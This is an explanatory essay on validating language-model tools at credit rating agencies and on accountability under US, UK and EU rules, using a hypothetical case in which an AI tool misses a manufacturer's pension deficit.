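An agency can test what is checkable now, such as whether the tool copied the debt correctly and whether it gives the same score twice. A tool that only extracts figures needs little other testing. If the tool proposes scores for business profile or management, these tests can show that it behaves consistently and uses real facts, but not that its scores predict default. The agency will learn whether they do only slowly, as it does with its analysts' scores.

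### Testing a language model

An ordinary scorecard gives the same total every time someone enters the same figures, but a language model may not. The agency can test for this by running the same file many times. If a tool leaves out Halden's pension deficit in one run out of ten, a single run will probably look fine, but 29 runs have about a 95% chance of including at least one omission. The agency should then check how the variation affects the rating. Business profile scores that vary between 8 and 9 make no difference to a company in the middle of the A range, but they take Halden's total from 11.0 down to 10.6, close to the 10.5 at which BB+ becomes BBB-.

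Repeated runs are also useful in everyday work, because analysts can look more closely where the results differ. Consistent results can still be wrong, though. A tool with badly written instructions might omit the pension deficit every time and still pass a consistency test.

To test an AI tool, the agency needs a fixed set of reference cases, which are real or invented files with answers that analysts have worked out from the source documents. The agency runs the set before it first uses the tool and again whenever the supplier changes the model. It should also run the set on a schedule, since it may not know that the supplier has changed anything. Each time, it should compare results case by case as well as in total. Suppose the old version gets 142 of 150 cases right and the new one gets 145, but four of the new version's five misses are pension notes that the old version read correctly.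 Despite its higher score, the new version could be worse for an agency that rates a lot of manufacturers.

A tool that misreads 2% of files would still get all 150 reference cases right about one time in 20, so a perfect score does not rule out that error rate. The cases also become less useful as a test if staff keep adjusting the tool's instructions until every case passes, because the instructions end up fitted to those cases. The review function could hold back some cases that the people writing the instructions never see.

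Sensitivity to wording calls for two kinds of test. In the first, an analyst makes changes that should not affect the result, such as rephrasing the instructions, reordering the notes to the accounts, replacing "pension deficit" with "net defined benefit liability" or changing Halden's name, and checks that the debt figure stays at $800 million. In the second, the analyst makes a change that should affect it, such as adding a $100 million loan to a note on page 140, and checks that the figure rises by $100 million. A tool that passed only the first kind of test might be ignoring the notes.

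Explanations are the hardest part to test. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 studies of language models in credit risk, and classifies written justifications and step-by-step reasoning prompts as ways of making a credit model explainable. None of the 22 earlier surveys it examined covered credit risk, language models and explanations together. A written justification is easy to get and pleasant to read, but it is an explanation only if it describes what actually led to the model's answer.

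Suppose a tool scores Halden's financial policy at 11 and explains that management intends to use the proceeds of the valve division to repay debt. An analyst can first check the source documents to see whether management said so. The analyst can then delete the plan from a copy of the file and run the tool again. If the score is still 11, the plan probably had little to do with it. But other facts in the file may have been enough to keep the score at 11, so the analyst might have to remove several of them in turn. Hu and Zhao ran a similar test when they changed one thing in a report, by planting a recommendation, and looked at what happened to the answer.

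The most expensive test is a parallel run, in which the tool works on the same files as analysts, who rate the companies as usual without seeing its output. It is worth the expense for any tool that will do work analysts now do. Counting how often the tool agrees with the analysts isn't enough, because analysts disagree with each other and sometimes make mistakes. Someone has to settle each difference by checking the company's accounts.

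Suppose an analyst and the AI tool each prepare figures from the same 200 files and differ on 30. A reviewer finds that the tool was wrong in 18, the analyst was wrong in seven, and both answers were defensible in five. If analysts stopped preparing the figures and only reviewed the tool's, they would have to catch at least 11 of its 18 errors, or 61%, to match their own record of seven errors. The reviewer should also check some of the 170 files on which the two agreed, because both can misread an obscure note.

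A parallel run tests the tool on the companies and documents the agency actually works with, which is a big advantage over public benchmarks. But it measures the tool under conditions that end with the run, because analysts will then see the tool's output before they have formed a view. Repeating the parallel run on a sample of files every year or so would help to show whether the analysts' own accuracy has slipped.

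### Guidance written for banks

Banks have had much more detailed guidance on testing models than rating agencies have. For 15 years the main US document was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

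The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not apply to rating agencies, but an agency could use much of it. Validation checks whether a model's design makes sense, compares its output with real outcomes, and continues while the model is in use. It normally comes before first use, but a bank that can't wait should limit how staff use the model or monitor it more closely. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" from experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. The CPDO committee at Moody's had the standing to act on a known error but lacked the independence.

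The recommendation to compare a model's results with outcomes suits scorecards particularly well, because they rely heavily on expert judgement and the comparison helps to evaluate that judgement too. An agency could keep analysts' business profile scores and test how well these alone ranked the companies that later defaulted or fell below investment grade.

The guidance is also useful for models bought from a supplier. Even if a bank never sees the supplier's code or data, it should still try to understand the model's design, check its performance and keep monitoring its results. Banks that use Moody's lending software are in this position, and so is a rating agency that licenses a language model.

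But the Federal Reserve and its partners left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, in a footnote that describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving". They also excluded simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets. Halden's scorecard is arguably simple arithmetic, and the software that reads Halden's accounts is generative AI, so an agency that adopted the guidance word for word might find that it covered neither. The guidance isn't binding on banks, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

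In April the regulators said they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework ranks uses by the consequences of failure and the degree of human oversight, not how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. That is sensible for a bank's payments but would be a poor guide for a rating agency, where the committee may vote on an internal draft.

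*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, points out that testing a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or a supplier can change it. This is the most important point for validation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. An average would hide the failures of a tool that reads 98% of accounts perfectly but misses the same kind of pension note in the rest. Like the April guidance, the OCC framework creates no new requirements.

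The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, has kept one set of principles and is extending its use. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) covers banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. In *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), the PRA told these firms to judge their stress-test models against the same principles.

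The principles do not name a technology. In a letter summarised by Financial Institutions News, the regulators said they had deliberately included factors relevant to AI and meant to build on the principles during 2026. The PRA (2025) had discussed how to apply them to AI with 21 firms the previous October. The principles avoid the gap in the American guidance, but firms must work out what each one means for a system that can give different answers to the same question.

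The FCA, not the PRA, regulates rating agencies. In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice across the firms it regulates. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it, and some had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving its uses. Much of the FCA's publication concerns the treatment of consumers, whom rating agencies don't serve, and it proposed no new rules, but the gaps it found in testing could easily occur at an agency too.

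### What agencies disclose

Agencies publish much more about how their ratings perform than about how they validate them. S&P's annual default study, for example, counts defaults by rating category and tracks rating changes. ESMA also publishes performance statistics for the agencies it supervises, but their accuracy depends on the data the agencies submit, as the errors at Moody's Deutschland showed. These figures measure the combined performance of the scorecard, the analysts, the committee and any AI. If an AI tool made Moody's ratings slightly worse in 2026, the default statistics could not separate its effect from that of a weak economy.

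Moody's has described its preparations and principles for AI, but its executives have not told investors how often analysts correct the tools. That figure, with a short account of how Moody's obtained it, would be more useful than another statement of principle.

ESMA's *Technical Advice on Revisions to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 447/2012* (2024), sent to the European Commission, mostly concerns environmental and social factors, but it also proposes that rating agencies disclose how they validate their methodologies. Nineteen organisations, nine of them rating agencies, responded to the consultation, and most didn't object to the idea. Some argued that agencies already do their best at validation, and that publishing details would put small agencies with less data and shorter records at a disadvantage. ESMA settled on disclosure of the general process. Investors would learn what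 kinds of test an agency runs, but not necessarily whether a particular methodology passed.

Two of the other proposals affect validation itself. One would have the regulation on rating agencies state explicitly, for the first time, that the review function is responsible for validation. Most respondents supported this, and some said that agencies already worked that way. ESMA's 2026 guidelines now include the same expectation. The other proposal would require validators to assess whether the data used to develop a methodology are complete, accurate and appropriate.

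Some respondents worried that this duty would extend to the data used in applying a methodology, and argued that agencies should be able to rely on sources they consider reliable. ESMA's final wording limited the duty to development data. The proposal would therefore make an agency check the historical accounts it used to build the manufacturers' scorecard, but would not specifically cover a debt figure that a tool later copies from Halden's accounts. If the agency treats a language model as part of the methodology, the developer's training text is arguably development data too, and no agency could assess that text for completeness.

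ESMA also asked whether agencies should disclose more about their use of AI. Most respondents agreed that this could help the market but thought changing the law might be premature, and several wanted to see the effects of the EU's general AI law first. They were keenest on disclosure where AI helps assess creditworthiness, and saw less need for it where AI only saves time, as in document review. However, the tool lost Halden's pension deficit while doing this kind of work. ESMA made no changes as a result of the responses.

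## Who answers for a rating made with AI

Suppose the AI model that reads Halden's accounts belongs to an outside supplier. In March the supplier updates it, and the new version skips notes longer than two pages. It misses the $200 million pension deficit, so the scorecard indicates BBB- instead of BB+, and the analyst and the committee agree. Halden sells $400 million of bonds, and a fund that may hold only investment-grade debt buys $10 million of them. In June an analyst working on another manufacturer spots the fault. The agency downgrades Halden to BB+, and the fund sells at 95 cents on the dollar, losing $500,000.

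People asking who was responsible could mean three things. The first is who had the task of checking the debt figure. The second is who is answerable for the failure, which means explaining it to a supervisor and perhaps paying a penalty. The third is who, if anyone, is liable to the fund, which means compensating it for its loss. The table applies all three to the Halden rating under the EU's rules for rating agencies.

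| Party | Task | Answerable to ESMA | Liable to the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | Keep the model working as its contract promises | No | No |
| Lead analyst | Check the debt figure against the accounts | Through the agency | No |
| Committee members | Question the analysis and vote | Through the agency | No |
| Senior executives | Choose the supplier, monitor it and decide how much time analysts get for checks | Responsible for outsourced work | No, but their conduct may decide the fund's case |
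| The agency | Issue and monitor the rating | Yes, and ESMA can fine it | Only for intent or gross negligence |

The supplier caused the error but faces the least risk from it. It has no contract with the fund, and its contract with the agency may well cap what it owes when the software fails. The people at the agency are easier to identify. The EU regulation, as published by ESMA, requires an agency to document who is responsible for what, and to record which analysts worked on each rating and who approved it. It doesn't specifically require a record of which AI model supplied the debt figure.

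### What the signer signs

In the United States, Rule 17g-7 (eCFR, *Disclosure requirements*) requires a person responsible for each rating action to sign a statement about it. The signer attests that, to the best of their knowledge, no other business activity influenced the rating, the rating rests solely on the merits of the borrower or security, and it is an independent evaluation of credit risk.

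The SEC adopted this wording in 2014 to address conflicts of interest. The person who signed for Halden could have done so honestly, because nobody had pressured the committee and everybody believed the debt was $600 million. The signer does not state that the figures are right or that anyone checked them, so the statement is a poor safeguard against an AI tool's mistakes. An investor who has only heard that a named person signs for every rating might think it is a good one.

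An agency could have more trouble with the word "independent", because some large technology companies both develop AI models and sell bonds. If an agency used such a company's model to help rate that company's debt, the signer would have to consider carefully whether the evaluation was independent, even if the model had only summarised the accounts.

The form that goes with the signature has more room for disclosure. It must cover the reliability, accuracy and quality of the data behind the rating, and up to five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they proved wrong. An agency could use it to disclose that software extracted the figures and that an analyst compared them with the accounts. The rule doesn't mention AI, though, and Halden's form would probably have described the company's audited accounts as reliable, which they were, even though the copy of them was not. The missing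 pension deficit wouldn't have appeared among the five assumptions either, because nobody knew they were assuming anything about it.

The rule requires a signature for new ratings, upgrades and downgrades, and for affirmations and withdrawals that follow a review. If a surveillance tool fails to flag a company in trouble and no review follows, nobody signs for leaving its rating unchanged.

The U.S. Code also requires an annual report on an agency's internal controls, including a description of management's responsibility for them. The chief executive must sign a statement taking responsibility for the report, again to the best of their knowledge, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). This signature relates more directly to the failure at Halden's agency. If the updated model skipped pension notes at 40 manufacturers, each person who signed for one of those ratings saw a single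 file that looked normal, but the chief executive had vouched for the controls that should have caught the update.

### Owning up to the error

U.S. federal Rule 17g-8 requires a rating agency to have policies designed to ensure that it promptly publishes notice of a significant error it finds in a procedure or methodology, including a model, if the error may change current ratings.

One analyst's typing mistake would not count, since the methodology was sound. The supplier's update is harder to classify. If the agency treats the document reader as a model, a fault that may change 40 ratings is plainly significant. If the agency calls it an analytical tool, it could argue that the methodology contained no error and publish 40 downgrades without mentioning the software. Investors would then not know why 40 manufacturers had been downgraded in one week. The notice is meant to let them tell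 a change in the borrowers from a mistake by the agency, and they need that whatever the agency calls the software.

The rule also requires an agency to apply a material change in its methodology consistently to all the current and future ratings it covers. If the agency responded by writing into its methodology that analysts must enter pension deficits by hand, they would have to do so for every manufacturer it rates, not just for Halden and the others where somebody noticed the problem.

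The rule is stricter about conflicts of interest than about mistakes. When an agency discovers that a conflict influenced a rating, it has 15 calendar days to revise or affirm the rating. If it does neither, it must put the rating on watch and explain why. When a software fault distorts a rating, the agency must publish promptly but has no fixed deadline. The CPDO committee at Moody's took about a year to begin downgrading after an analyst found the coding error, so a deadline would be useful for software faults too.

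UK-registered agencies must report mistakes in applying a methodology to the FCA, so the agency would have to report the wrong debt figure for Halden. The FCA also expects the agency to find the root cause, plan a remedy and let the board see how far the errors extend. It expects reports of errors in ratings that a UK agency endorses as well as in those it issues. Endorsement allows a rating from an affiliate abroad to count in the UK, so an agency may have to report an error by analysts in New York to the FCA.

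All of these duties start when the agency learns of the error, and the supplier may know first. An agency that wants to report promptly should require the supplier by contract to warn it about changes and known faults.

### When a supplier does part of the work

Under guidelines that took effect on 1 October 2026, ESMA holds a rating agency's executives responsible for outsourced work. It expects the agency to investigate a supplier before appointing it, tell the supplier clearly what it must deliver, and include outsourced work in its internal audits.

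Some agencies wanted these expectations to apply only to important work, but ESMA refused in its December 2025 final report on the guidelines. It expects controls over every outsourcing arrangement, including those with other companies in the same group, although the controls can be lighter where less is at stake. That seems right for AI. Reading accounts used to be a job for beginners and might not have counted as important work, yet it was enough to move Halden across the investment-grade line. Including group companies also matters, because Moody's had errors in models that it outsourced from a sister company.

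The final report also distinguishes responsibility from accountability. An agency's board can delegate responsibility for approving internal policies and monitoring their review, for instance to a control function, but it remains accountable. In the Halden case, the board could assign someone to monitor the supplier, but it would still be accountable to ESMA for the failure.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on financial firms' technology, requires rating agencies to manage the risks from their technology suppliers, whether or not buying the technology counts as outsourcing. An agency would therefore gain little by arguing that it has only bought software. That argument is fair for a program that runs on the agency's own computers, but weaker for a model that the supplier hosts and can change at any time.

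ESMA also expects agencies to separate tasks so that no one is solely responsible for approving their own work. ESMA's example is that the people who did the analysis for a credit rating should not approve the rating alone. The draft was stricter, but ESMA returned to its older wording after agencies complained.

If an AI agent wrote Halden's whole analysis, the more natural reading of this rule is that the analyst who used the agent carried out the analysis, and somebody else has to approve it. The guidelines refer to staff members, and an AI agent isn't one. The agency could claim that the agent did the work and the analyst approved it, so two parties were involved and a committee was unnecessary. But that would use a rule against human error and conflicts to justify having one fewer person look at the rating.

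### What supervisors have said about AI

Very little of the rulebook for rating agencies names AI, and the most detailed passage has the least legal force.

| Text | What it covers | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| EU rating regulation | Sound internal controls and effective risk assessment | Binding, and ESMA can fine an agency |
| DORA | Technology risk, including from suppliers | Binding |
| ESMA's guidelines (in force October 2026) | Risks from new technologies, as part of risk management | Agencies must make every effort to comply |
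| ESMA's final report (December 2025) | AI strategy, governance, disclosure and controls | Explains the guidelines but adds no duty |
| FCA's review (May 2026) | AI in surveillance | Restates existing UK rules |

In the guidelines themselves, AI appears in the list of abbreviations and in one paragraph about how advanced an agency's controls should be. That paragraph covers the possible use of AI to do the checking, for example in the compliance department, but not the need to check AI itself.

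ESMA explains its position more fully in the final report. It thinks a company that uses AI should have internal controls mature enough to manage the risks throughout the system's life. It lists an AI strategy with ethics and principles, suitable governance and risk management, sufficient disclosure and documentation, and controls over design, modelling, training, evaluation and deployment. The list is sensible, but an agency that licenses a model has no control over how the supplier trained it.

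An agency does not break the law merely by lacking an AI strategy that ESMA mentioned in the introduction to a final report. Agencies don't have to report whether they comply with the guidelines, since ESMA judges that through its ordinary supervision. But the regulation does require an agency's risk assessment to be effective, and ESMA could say that it was not if the agency had never considered what would happen when its supplier changed the model. The list then shows what a better agency would have done. ESMA also says that it drew on its past enforcement decisions in writing the guidelines, citing cases against Fitch, Moody's, S&P and Scope Ratings, a smaller European agency. Agencies would therefore be unwise to ignore the list.

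In the one sentence on AI in its May 2026 review, the FCA listed consistency and earlier warning among the benefits of AI in surveillance, provided that the rating agency manages biases and other risks. But a consistent tool can still make errors, for example by skipping every long pension note.

The FCA's other expectations may improve oversight more than that sentence does. It expects the analysts and approvers in an annual review to be as senior and experienced as those who made the original rating. A rating agency therefore shouldn't have its most junior analysts clear the alerts from a surveillance tool while experienced analysts work on new ratings.

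### Why the EU AI Act mostly misses corporate ratings

The EU's AI Act imposes its main requirements, including human oversight, on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. One such use is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal entities. A tool that assesses only companies falls outside that category, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Its example is a system that judges companies by their balance sheets and financial statements, which fairly describes the tool that read Halden's accounts. The draft also excludes systems that assess an owner who is backing a loan to their company, because the company is the main beneficiary.

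Adding a person to the process would not change the classification, because the Commission looks at what the provider intends the system to do. A bank can't, for example, take a consumer scoring model out of the high-risk category by having an employee approve each score. Likewise, an AI that determined corporate ratings without a committee would not become high-risk under this heading.

If a supplier sells one system for scoring both consumers and companies, the system is high-risk even if a rating agency uses it only for companies. It is less clear whether a system is high-risk when an agency uses it to rate securities backed by household debt. For example, an AI tool might estimate each homeowner's chance of default in a pool of 5,000 mortgages in order to rate the bonds backed by that pool. Under a literal reading of the rule, the tool evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons,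 but the homeowners already have their loans, and no decision about any of them depends on the result. An agency that rates such bonds has more reason to take legal advice than one that rates manufacturers.

The Commission issued these guidelines as a draft for consultation, so the final wording may differ. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet either. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The reasons given in the amending regulation, published on the EU's law site, EUR-Lex, are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

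One duty in the Act does apply to rating agencies. Anyone who deploys AI must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who use it, taking into account their knowledge and the setting. The amended version makes clear that deployers don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Useful training would have taught Halden's analyst that a tool can leave out a note without any sign that it has done so.

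It seems odd that, from December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of an AI that scores Halden's finance director for a personal loan, but not of one that helps to rate $400 million of Halden's bonds. This is because the Act's high-risk list covers threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, while investors' losses are left to financial regulators. The weakness in this division is that those regulators have so far put their most specific expectations about AI in an explanatory report.

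### What the fund could recover

A fund that loses money on a bad rating usually has no contract with the agency, because the issuer paid for the rating. Article 35a of the EU regulation, which ESMA also publishes, gives investors a claim anyway. To recover its $500,000, the fund would need to establish several things:

- The agency committed one of the infringements listed in the regulation, and this affected the rating.
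- It did so intentionally or with gross negligence.
- The fund reasonably relied on the rating when it decided to buy, hold or sell.
- The infringement caused the loss.

An incorrect rating of Halden is not in itself an infringement, so the fund would have to point to something like inadequate internal controls. The fund must give the court accurate and detailed information, but the proof is in the agency's logs, and the court must take into account that the fund may not have access to them. If the agency never saved the AI tool's first output, the logs may contain little evidence.

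Investors suing over the rating would also have difficulty with the question of reliance. EU law expects regulated investors to make their own credit assessment and not to rely mechanically on ratings. A fund that bought Halden's bonds only because they were rated BBB- might lose its claim for that reason. A fund that had studied the accounts would have to explain why it also missed the pension note.

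The hardest part is gross negligence. An agency that tested the tool, had analysts check its work and missed one update was probably careless at most. An agency whose own tests had shown the tool skipping pension notes, and whose managers kept using it to save time, would be in a much worse position. The regulation leaves the meaning of gross negligence to national law, so a claim based on the same facts might succeed in one country and fail in another. The UK kept the same test in its version of *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). There, an infringement is intentional only if the agency's senior management acted deliberately to commit it, so what the executives knew about the tool could matter more than what the analyst did.

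This may discourage testing, because an agency that doesn't test its tool has no damaging results in its files. Courts could remove much of that advantage by treating a failure to test as gross negligence, but no agency can be sure they would.

Supervisors have less to prove. ESMA fined Moody's Deutschland in 2026 for negligent failures, without finding gross negligence. In the Halden case, the agency might therefore pay a fine while the fund recovers nothing.

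Borrowers can claim as well. Suppose the tool had counted the pension deficit twice, bringing debt to $1 billion, and Halden had received BB instead of BB+. Based on the yields Fracassi and colleagues studied, the lost notch would cost it at least $1 million a year in interest. Halden could sue under the same test, unless the infringement resulted from its own misleading information. An agency can limit its liability in advance only if the limit is reasonable, proportionate and allowed by national law, and it can't exclude liability altogether.

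In the United States, antifraud law applies to ratings, but missing a pension note is a mistake, not deception. A fund would need to show much more than the error.

### When insurance regulators stop believing a rating

Some users of ratings can reject one without proving that the agency was at fault. US insurance regulators, for instance, can use their own assessment instead. An insurer that owned Halden's bonds might then have to hold more capital against them. The agency's rating would stay in place and the agency would pay no fine or damages, but it would have a harder time selling ratings to insurers who could no longer count on using them.

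This check matters most for private ratings, where even the US disclosure form goes only to those who can see the rating. SEC staff cite the association's finding that small and medium-sized agencies issue over 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments, and have observed that Egan-Jones and KBRA issue most of them. An insurer that benefits from a high rating has little reason to ask how the agency produced it, so the regulators may be the only outsiders who both see the rating and want it to be accurate.

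The process would probably not have caught Halden. When agencies disagree about a company, the average gap is more than a notch, so BBB- for a BB+ company looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Regulators are better placed to spot a rating that is wrong by several notches, or an agency whose ratings are consistently high. If an AI tool made every private rating a little too generous, the pattern might show up in the regulators' comparisons before anybody found the fault.

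### Whether one person should answer for the rating

Agencies and their supervisors could go further and make one named person answer for everything in a rating, including what the AI contributed. The best argument for this is the case of Moody's Deutschland, where the error files went unread for two years and the repaired process now has a named owner. Accounts can also go unread in a committee, because each member can assume that another has read them. A person whose name is on the rating has a reason to ask for the accounts, and to refuse when a manager wants to publish the rating before anyone has read them.

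This person could be blamed for errors they could not see. Halden's analyst didn't know that the supplier had updated the model, and may have had an hour to check a 200-page report. The executives who chose the supplier and set the workload would be further from the mistake and so harder to blame. At S&P's ratio of ratings to analysts, an analyst who signed for each of their ratings once a year would sign about 13 a week. Even allowing for bonds that share a borrower, that could be too many for a signature to show that the analyst had checked the rating.

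Blame can also make people hide mistakes. The CPDO committee kept quiet about a coding error to protect Moody's reputation, and a person protecting their own job would feel even more pressure to do so. The EU regulation requires that staff who report a colleague's illegal conduct suffer no negative consequences, but this doesn't help an analyst who discovers their own mistake.

The US phrase "to the best knowledge" addresses the worry about unseen errors by protecting a signer who could not have known of them, but it equally protects one who chose not to look. A statement of what the signer did would be better, such as "I compared the debt figure with the notes to the accounts." An analyst who never opened the notes could not honestly sign this. One who read them but overlooked a line could sign it, and the agency would then know that it needed a better check, not a new analyst. The statement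 would become boilerplate in time, but an auditor could still test it against the file.

People should also answer for what they control. At Halden's agency, the analyst would answer for the comparison with the accounts. A named owner of the AI tool would answer for rerunning the reference cases after the March update, and an executive for the decision to use the tool and the hours allowed for checking it. Each of the three would have a different task, so the records would show which one was not done, although they might still blame each other, as five committee members can. A very small agency would struggle to fill these roles. Demotech reported only three analysts, so one person there might have to both own the tool and use it.

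The case for naming an owner for each AI tool seems strong, but it is much weaker for making a single analyst answer for the whole rating, unless the analyst can see the tool's sources, has time to read them, and can refuse to sign without being punished.
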